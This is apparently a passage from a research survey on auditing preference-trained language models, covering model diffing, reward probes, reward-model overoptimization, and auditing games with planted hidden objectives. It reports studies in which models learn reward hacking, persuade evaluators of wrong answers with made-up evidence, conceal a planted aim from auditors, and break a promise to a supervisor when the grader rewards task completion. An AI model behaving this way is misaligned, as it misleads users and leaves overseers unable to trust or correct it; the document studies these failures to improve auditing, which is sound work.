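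The categories also give conflicting evidence about style. Boughorbel and colleagues argue that the growth in template-following features explains why the SimPO version often writes better-structured answers, but features for structured output, which includes lists and tables, fell from eight to four. The researchers also link the loss of code and mathematics features to the Arena results, but the coding rating rose even with style control, and the mathematics benchmark score didn't fall.

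The labels are uncertain because Claude saw only the strongest examples and the researchers don't report testing its descriptions on new text. Minder and colleagues did run such a test, giving a language model a description and asking it to distinguish passages that activated the feature from similar ones that didn't.

Boughorbel and colleagues call the findings preliminary on a poster about the study, and they acknowledge in the paper that they can't establish what caused the performance differences. The study's best evidence about style is still the change in Arena ratings under style control, which requires no access to the models' internals.

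### Probing for the learned reward

A different approach is to look for the reward itself in the model's activations. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, use the term "learned feedback patterns" for changes in activations that help a model earn more reward. They tried to estimate these patterns with probes, simple models that predict a property from activations.

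In one experiment, researchers used PPO to train three small language models to continue film reviews positively. The reward came from a published list that rates words from −4 to +4, so the researchers knew exactly which words training had rewarded. They compared each trained model's activations on sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and used the distance from the neutral sentence's activations to estimate how strongly the model favored or disfavored a word. They then trained a linear probe to predict this estimate from sparse autoencoder features in the five layers that training had changed most.

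The probes' predictions hardly matched the true word ratings. The rank correlations were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and only the last was statistically significant. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, correctly classifying 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative words. But one of them gave "precious" a score of −0.81, when its true rating was +2.7.

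In another experiment, Marks and colleagues used DPO to make models, including a small Gemma, either more helpful or more toxic. Probes separated favored from disfavored text with at least 99.8% accuracy. But a language model may represent toxic and harmless text differently before any preference tuning, so this result doesn't show that the models learned the distinction from DPO. The researchers compared the word-rating probes with an untrained probe, but a more useful control is the same probe trained on the starting checkpoint's activations. An auditor testing whether tuning taught a model to favor flattery would also need that control.

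### Strong traces from narrow training data

Researchers often test these methods on models with a known, planted change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns that such tests can be much too easy. It examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking.

The method averages the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training topic. When the researchers converted this average difference into its most closely related tokens, 20–80% were still relevant to the topic. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts made its answers resemble the training data.

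A language model acting as an auditor identified at least the general topic or problem for 91% of the models when it had these results and could send each model five prompts. Without the results, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. The training documents all share a topic, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. Removing this constant difference made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and, for two of the three models in this test, better at predicting ordinary web text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during training, the auditor's average grade never exceeded the level for naming the general topic. Broad chat tuning left few or no traces.

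The goblin models that Zhao and colleagues trained were also narrowly fine-tuned, since every training answer mentioned goblins. A method that easily finds goblins in their activations might find nothing in GPT-5.5, where goblins were a minor by-product of much broader training. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning and uses BatchTopK to avoid the faults of the L1 penalty, but success on narrowly tuned models wouldn't show that it can detect the effects of ordinary preference training.

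### From a changed feature to a changed style

Suppose a feature for numbered lists is stronger in a tuned model, and the model also writes more lists. The feature might cause the lists, or it might only respond to lists already in the text while something else produces them. To find out, the auditor has to change the feature and see how the model's writing changes.

Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates an answer. Dumas and colleagues steered a model with two of the refusal features from Gemma 2 2B as it answered "How do I make cheese?" It refused on safety grounds when steered with the feature for harmful instructions, and because of harmful stereotypes when steered with the feature for stereotypes. These features can therefore produce different kinds of refusal, even when the question gives no reason to refuse.

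Steering shows what a feature can do when an auditor forces it on. To learn whether the tuned model relies on that feature in ordinary use, the auditor has to remove it. Marks and colleagues removed features that GPT-4 had identified as relevant to positive reviews from three tuned models. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but stayed at 1.43 in the third. Most of what these models had learned evidently didn't depend on the selected features.

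Removal also needs a control, because any disturbance to the activations can change the writing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses the difference between the model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens. This is a better control than a random direction, which may have little effect on the later layers.

Suppose lists appear in 20% of the starting checkpoint's answers and 60% of the tuned model's. Removing the list feature from the tuned model lowers the share of answers with lists to 30%, while removing a control direction lowers it to 55%. After subtracting the control's 5-point drop, about 25 points of the 40-point rise depend on the feature. If correctness stays the same when the feature is removed, the extra lists probably weren't helping the model get answers right. If correctness falls, the feature may support useful organization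 as well as formatting.

Boughorbel and colleagues did not run this kind of test. They could start by removing each of the four template-following features in the SimPO version and measuring the changes in length, lists and correctness. If removing the features changed none of these more than removing a control direction did, the features would not explain the model's higher ranking.

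## Answers that convince evaluators without being more correct

When people or judges rate a model more highly after training, its answers may be better or only more persuasive. An auditor can't tell which from measurements of style, because a count of quotations, for example, includes quotations that support wrong answers. On a task with a known answer, the auditor can check whether the answers people approve are correct.

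In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this check before and after reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so their comparison isolates the reinforcement learning stage.

### Approval and correctness of the same answers

One task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The answer key came from people who had read the passage without a time limit. The other task used the benchmark APPS. The policy wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

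For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. A pilot study showed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

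Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew which model had written an answer, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
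|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but evaluators approved a larger share of the wrong answers (the false-positive rate). Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only for questions that both models got wrong, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the model missed.

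The published figures also show roughly where the extra approval went. Let $A$ be the share of answers that evaluators approved, $C$ the share that were correct, $E$ the evaluators' error rate, and $W$ the share that were both wrong and approved. Evaluators err by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so $E = W + C - (A - W)$, which gives

$$W = \frac{A + E - C}{2}$$

If $C$ stayed the same, $W$ rose by 14.35 points in programming, which accounts for all of the extra approval. With the Arena reward, $W$ rose by 8.4 points, out of a 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approvals of right answers fell by 4.8. Evaluators of that policy were wrong more than half the time.

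The trained policies wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting checkpoint's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clearer structure made the error easy to find. An auditor who counted helper functions would have noticed the change in style, but not that evaluators were approving more wrong programs.

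Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting checkpoint's (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. The reward is a likelier cause, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the policies became more accurate and the false-positive rate rose much less.

### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found that the reading task was nearly impossible to learn. The reward models scored each argument without the passage it was about, so they couldn't check the answer. During PPO, the policy received only the first part of the passage, fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this was too little to determine the right answer for 86–88% of questions. When they reran the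 original training, the policy picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Arena-reward experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, full passages, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The older model or its prompt must therefore also have contributed to the original result.

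The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they didn't retrain the policies for the task-specific reward or for programming. The programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original team says they deliberately withheld the passage to imitate judges with no time to read it, and that cutting off long inputs is common in practice. But their paper presented the setup as a standard pipeline and didn't mention either limit. The human results are still good evidence that a policy can become more convincing without becoming more correct when its reward can't measure correctness, though they provide little evidence about how often this happens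 when the reward does measure it.

### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these choices to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a fine-tuned GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

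They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting checkpoint by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$ and found that two simple curves fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly it later bends down. Each method and proxy has its own fitted values. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

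If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for a reinforcement learning run, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when $d \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. By a divergence of about 148, the entire gain is gone, although the proxy's score has kept rising.

Gao and colleagues think most of the decline comes from extrapolation. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the problem. A KL penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as early stopping would, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a larger divergence doesn't show that one method has overoptimised more than the other.

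Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature these policies exploit.

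Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that, under common assumptions, the true reward in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. If it rises and then starts to fall, drawing more samples won't raise it again.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain measured by the gold model grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Extra divergence therefore stops helping once the number of comparisons limits the gain, and extra comparisons help very slowly. By this formula, doubling a gain limited by 1,000 comparisons would take $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, comparisons.

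Researchers still use gold models to test remedies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that a policy gets worse when the proxy scores a poor answer above its group's average, because the update then makes that answer more likely. Their method gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of its update. It had the highest win rate under the gold model in most of their tests.

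But a gold model is still a reward model. If it also scores answers higher for having lists, as the proxy does, extra lists will be counted as real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, including cases where labelers choose an answer that only appears to be right. Wen and colleagues tried to measure that gap.

### LLM judges and tests with known answers

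In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared an LLM judge's preferences with results on SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests with known answers. The benchmark has 152,380 items covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They measured three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO. The comparison isolates the effect of DPO, which trains on preferences but is not reinforcement learning. The table shows the changes in points.

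| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judge's scores rose and world knowledge fell every time. The changes in instruction following are within the margins of error, about 3.5 points on each score. Only the Magpie model became much safer. However, the judge and SOS-Bench used different prompts, so these results don't show that the answers the judge preferred were less accurate.

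Editing the answers tests the judge more directly. The researchers changed one important fact by hand in each answer from the Magpie model after DPO. They also had GPT-4o mini write a shorter version and a sarcastic version of each. The factual errors lowered the judge's score by 13%, shortening by 63%, and sarcasm by 96%.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judge weighs style more heavily than correctness. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since sarcasm affected whole answers and the factual edit changed only one claim. The judge may also have missed some of the errors, rather than detecting them and giving them little weight. Either way, its score is a poor substitute for an independent check of correctness.

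When judges scored several qualities separately, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the overall score, because a judge's overall impression of an answer may influence its scores for individual qualities.

### Which answers receive the extra reward

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined individual answers to see whether gains in reward went to good or bad ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They started each policy from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and trained it with GRPO, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

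The simplest reward scored only whether the policy answered or refused. Refusing a risky prompt earned +3 and answering it earned −3, while refusing a harmless prompt earned −1.5 and answering it earned +1.5. If the policy assigns probability $q$ to a prompt being risky, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is above one third, so this reward can favor refusing a prompt that is probably harmless. A second reward also gave credit for sharing words with a reference answer.

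After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the "oracle" that judged the answers. Yao and colleagues report four measures.

- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's answers that the oracle rejects as exploiting the reward, for example by refusing a harmless request.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among prompts where the training reward scores the trained policy's answer above the starting checkpoint's.
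- The reward–oracle gap is the average change in the oracle's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 10. Despite its name, it doesn't include the reward.
- The worse rate is the share of prompts on which that quality score fell.

| Reward | Model size | Reward hacking rate | Average change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or refuse only | 2B | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| | 32B | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| With reference answer | 2B | 25.5% | +0.21 |
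| | 32B | 11.9% | +0.22 |

In all four cases, failures were more common among the answers that had gained reward than among all answers (the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the reward hacking rate). The 32-billion-parameter policy trained with the reference answer improved on average, but its answers got worse on 26.4% of prompts. When the policy was trained with the simpler reward, its answers got worse on 54.9% of prompts.

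A third reward also gave credit for naming things visible in the image. It raised the reward hacking rate by another 2 to 3 points at every model size, probably because a policy could mention the right objects without using them to answer. On chart questions, a similar reward lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5% when a model checked whether the image supported the answer. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the more reliable check, but the task also differed.

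The oracle is a weaker standard than an answer key. It belongs to the same model family as the policies, and it partly measures style because its instructions count short stock refusals as a sign of hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate also has a misleading name. Yao and colleagues take it as evidence that training creates failures, but it can include cases where the starting checkpoint's answer was also wrong and only the reward is new.

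An auditor with an answer key can avoid this problem by recording whether each answer was correct before and after training. The table is an invented example with 100 prompts.

| Correctness before → after | Prompts | Reward rose | Average reward change | Contribution to total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 12 | 9 | +1.00 | 0.12 |
| Right → right | 44 | 18 | +0.25 | 0.11 |
| Wrong → wrong | 32 | 24 | +0.75 | 0.24 |
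| Right → wrong | 12 | 9 | +0.25 | 0.03 |
| All | 100 | 60 | +0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is 56% before and after training. Of the 60 answers that gained reward, 33 (55%) are wrong, compared with 44% of all answers. Only 9 of those 33 were right before training. The other 24 were already wrong and now score higher, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators.

The last column splits the reward gain by correctness, much as the earlier calculation for PPO split it by length. Answers that are wrong after training account for 0.27 of the 0.50 gain, or 54%, and newly corrected answers for only 24%. The remaining 22% comes from answers that were right both times. These may have become clearer or only more decorated, and we can't determine which from the answer key.

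To estimate how many answers switch between right and wrong by chance, the auditor can build the same table from two sets of answers by the starting checkpoint.

### When there is no answer key

Many requests have no single correct answer, and for some of them style is much of what the user wants. Making a condolence letter warmer probably improves it, so a reward for warmth isn't necessarily flawed. But the same warmth in a letter disputing a medical bill may not help get the bill corrected.

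Clear explanations matter even when an answer key exists. The reading policy that Wen and colleagues rewarded only for correct choices often wrote unconvincing explanations, and evaluators frequently marked its answers "unsure". A reader who can't follow the argument for a right answer has little reason to trust it, so clearer writing would make the answer more useful without changing its score for correctness.

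An auditor can still check parts of an open-ended answer. A letter about a bill, for example, should have the right dates and amounts, cite rules that exist, and ask for what the user wanted. If ratings rise but these don't improve, the higher ratings must come from something else, such as tone or organization. The auditor can find out how much each contributes by comparing answers with edited versions of them.

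Giving evaluators more time can also help. The auditor could have some people rate the letters after three minutes and medical billing specialists rate the same letters after an hour. If the trained model's lead shrinks or disappears with the specialists, it probably came from persuasion. If the lead remains, the letters may be better, though the specialists could share the other raters' taste in prose.

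A stronger test measures what happens when people use the answers. For an explanation of mortgages, the auditor could ask readers questions about a loan they haven't seen before. For the billing letters, the auditor could count how many bills the hospital corrects. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o lacked such a measure. The auditor should choose one before seeing the results.

For a poem, readers' opinions may be the only thing to measure. The auditor can then report which readers preferred the new style, by how much, and whether they still preferred it after reading twenty poems in that style.

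## A model trained to exploit reward-model biases, as a test for auditors

An audit that finds no reward exploitation may have missed it. To learn how often their methods miss it, auditors need models in which someone has planted it. Google DeepMind tested its diffing agent on planted habits, but an audit also has to explain why a model has a habit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore planted a cause by training a model to write in whatever way reward models supposedly prefer. They then asked teams who knew nothing about this training to investigate the model.

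### Planting the biases

The researchers started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished chat model, and invented 52 biases for fictional reward models. These reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and to numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days". When a user asks for a poem, they give higher scores to answers that add some rhymes about writing it.

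The model learned about the biases from about 520,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, that discuss a fictional Oxford study. The documents make clear that users don't share these biases.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to exploit 47 of the biases. To produce the training answers, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan in a hidden scratchpad. Afterwards they deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, leaving only the biased answers.

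In the reinforcement learning stage, another Claude model checked each answer and awarded points for exploiting the trained biases. Answers that mentioned reward-model errors received a large penalty, and a quarter of the prompts were designed to provoke such answers. On new prompts of this kind, the share of answers that discussed the biases fell from 39% to 3%.

### One aim or 47 habits

The researchers tried to keep the other five biases, including the one about poems, out of both fine-tuning stages. The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity. The rates don't start at zero because, for example, some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

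| | Trained biases | Held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Rewarding chocolate in recipes does not by itself teach a model to add rhymes to a poem. Only the documents connect the two, by describing both as features that reward models score highly. If training had taught 47 separate habits, the held-out biases should have stayed near 20%. Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the reinforcement learning stage, which raised the held-out biases by 11 points without rewarding them directly.

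The documents were essential to this result. When the researchers skipped them and kept the rest of the training, the held-out biases ended at 20%. The fine-tuning data had accidentally included a few examples of held-out biases, so the researchers also tried reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, and the held-out biases still became more common. Some of that increase could have come from answers that contained both kinds of bias and were rewarded for the trained one.

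Another test introduced new biases. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that either reward models or mathematicians prefer a certain feature, such as em dashes or the word "nuanced". It then answered a question about a different article. A model with fixed habits should respond the same way whichever group the article names. After fine-tuning, the model adopted the preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models. But a version trained without the documents also developed some of this difference, which the researchers can't explain, so the held-out biases are better evidence of a general aim.

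### The auditing game

Four teams investigated the finished model. To succeed, a team had to trace the rhymes about poems to reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, much as a developer's own auditors would. The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts.

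| Team | Access | Hours to the key discovery | Researcher-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Sparse autoencoder feature |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 | 31 | Odd behaviors, prefilled answers, sparse autoencoder features |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Prefilled answers, keyword search |
| 4 | Prompts only | Not found in 14+ | 70+ | |

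For all three successful teams, the key discovery was the documents about the Oxford study, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining sample they received.

One researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features the sentence activated. After inspecting almost 200, he found one that was most active on the synthetic documents. Team 2 first listed the model's odd behaviors, such as abruptly recommending films, and then gave the model this list. The eighth most active feature was about reward-model biases.

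Team 3 used prefilling: they wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. The beginning they wrote was a private note that included the words "I should remember not to mention". Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. A keyword search for either would have found the documents, but the team found them slightly sooner by searching for a fictional name that recurred in the data.

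Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors and never found the cause. It couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to show each quirk directly. The other teams could check this because they had the fine-tuning data. An outsider auditing a commercial model's style also lacks that data, so they can list the model's habits but would struggle to explain them.

The times are a poor guide to how well each method works. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after one member had solved the game before most of the others were awake. The 90-minute result is therefore the fastest from a group, not a typical one. Another researcher, who tried a prototype with the same kind of access, failed after nine hours.

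Marks and colleagues also found that Team 1 could have managed without the sparse autoencoder. When they entered the team's sentence into a search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, one of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. The autoencoder was more useful when an auditor had only an example of the behavior. A recipe full of chocolate could activate the bias features, while searching with such examples usually failed.

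Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an AI agent chat, data analysis and interpretability tools and had it play the same game. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

### The open Llama version

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and published it. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, so their results don't show what reinforcement learning does. DPO made both the trained and the held-out biases more common. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone didn't generalize as well.

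Another round of DPO taught the model to conceal its aim. An automated questioner often got the model to reveal the biases before this round, but almost never did afterward. Two indirect methods also stopped working. In one, the model writes the user's next message, and in the other it completes a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. On Anthropic's original model, these methods had revealed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

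The researchers then examined the model's activations with a public sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama. One feature was active where the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding a country's population, writing an unnecessary decimal or recommending a film. The same feature was active where the documents referred to the Oxford study.

The researchers describe this feature as related to reinforcement learning, but in the ordinary Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and only partly to machine learning. An auditor who relied on its usual meaning might have overlooked it. Several of the biases lead the model to insert technical-looking details, so some of the feature's activity may reflect those details, although that wouldn't explain the film recommendations. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature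 would have helped a team that didn't.

### Which tools helped in 2026

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. The behaviors include flattery, agreement with users' mistakes, and enthusiasm that grows during a conversation, but not exploitation of reward-model biases.

An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied text fragments for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Detecting flattery required no special tool because it appears in ordinary answers. One tool's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

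How the researchers planted a behavior mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger concealment training. On those models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar gap for a method that analyzes differences in weights. Anthropic's model and the Llama version both learned about their biases from documents, which may have made them easier to audit.

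Researchers have also tested newer tools on the Llama version itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 600 models with known planted behaviors to train a small set of add-on weights that makes a model describe its own behavior. With the add-on, the Llama version described 16 of its 52 biases over 100 general questions, including one held-out bias, compared with two without it. None of its answers mentioned trying to raise its reward-model score.

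The add-on also makes models report behaviors they don't have, so an auditor has to check each report against the model's answers. Tests of auditors should therefore include models with no planted behaviors. In a 2026 game, Anthropic mixed two such models with three saboteurs and asked an auditor to tell them apart.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) switch on their add-on weights only after the model has answered, so that it reviews its own answer under a more honest persona. They tested this on equal numbers of biased and clean answers from the Llama version.

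| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the add-on | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the add-on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

These results are for the best of several review prompts, and biased answers would be rarer in most real audits. If 50 of 1,000 answers were biased, the add-on would flag about 48 of them along with 45 clean ones, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. The written reviews are more informative than the flags, since they often name the bias or the Oxford study. In an empty conversation, the model with the add-on often wrote that it had reward-model biases and sometimes listed them.

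### Ordinary drift may involve no knowledge of the reward

Most of the successful methods look for traces of knowledge in documents about the biases, in features that respond to those documents, or in the model's statements about itself. A policy that drifts toward longer answers or more emoji may have no such knowledge, because training can reinforce a habit even if the policy doesn't represent the reward.

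The version of Anthropic's model trained without the documents is closer to ordinary drift. It picked up the rewarded habits less strongly and barely generalized to the held-out biases. Its auditors could not have found the Oxford study or gotten the model to reveal a secret, so they would have had to work from the preference data and reward scores, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

Even so, real reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer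 single ones, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. They measured the gap between the copies as the log-odds ratio of their rates of double quotation marks.

A model with a fixed habit might use double quotation marks 90% of the time in both copies, which gives a gap of zero. If the rate is 90% in the first copy and 50% in the second, the gap is 2.2, and the model is following the grader.

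The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the documents contrasted other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Because the checkpoints come from one training run, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning increased o3's sensitivity to graders' supposed preferences. It doesn't show that any of o3's existing habits arose this way, and the researchers again had to supply the information about the grader.

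An auditor who finds a habit needs to know whether it is a simple habit or a result of the model following its grader. Retraining without the reward may remove a simple habit, but a model that follows its grader may just adopt whatever it predicts the new reward will favor. In one test, the late o3 checkpoint broke a promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training the late checkpoint with a reward for honesty might make it honest only where it predicts that a grader will check.
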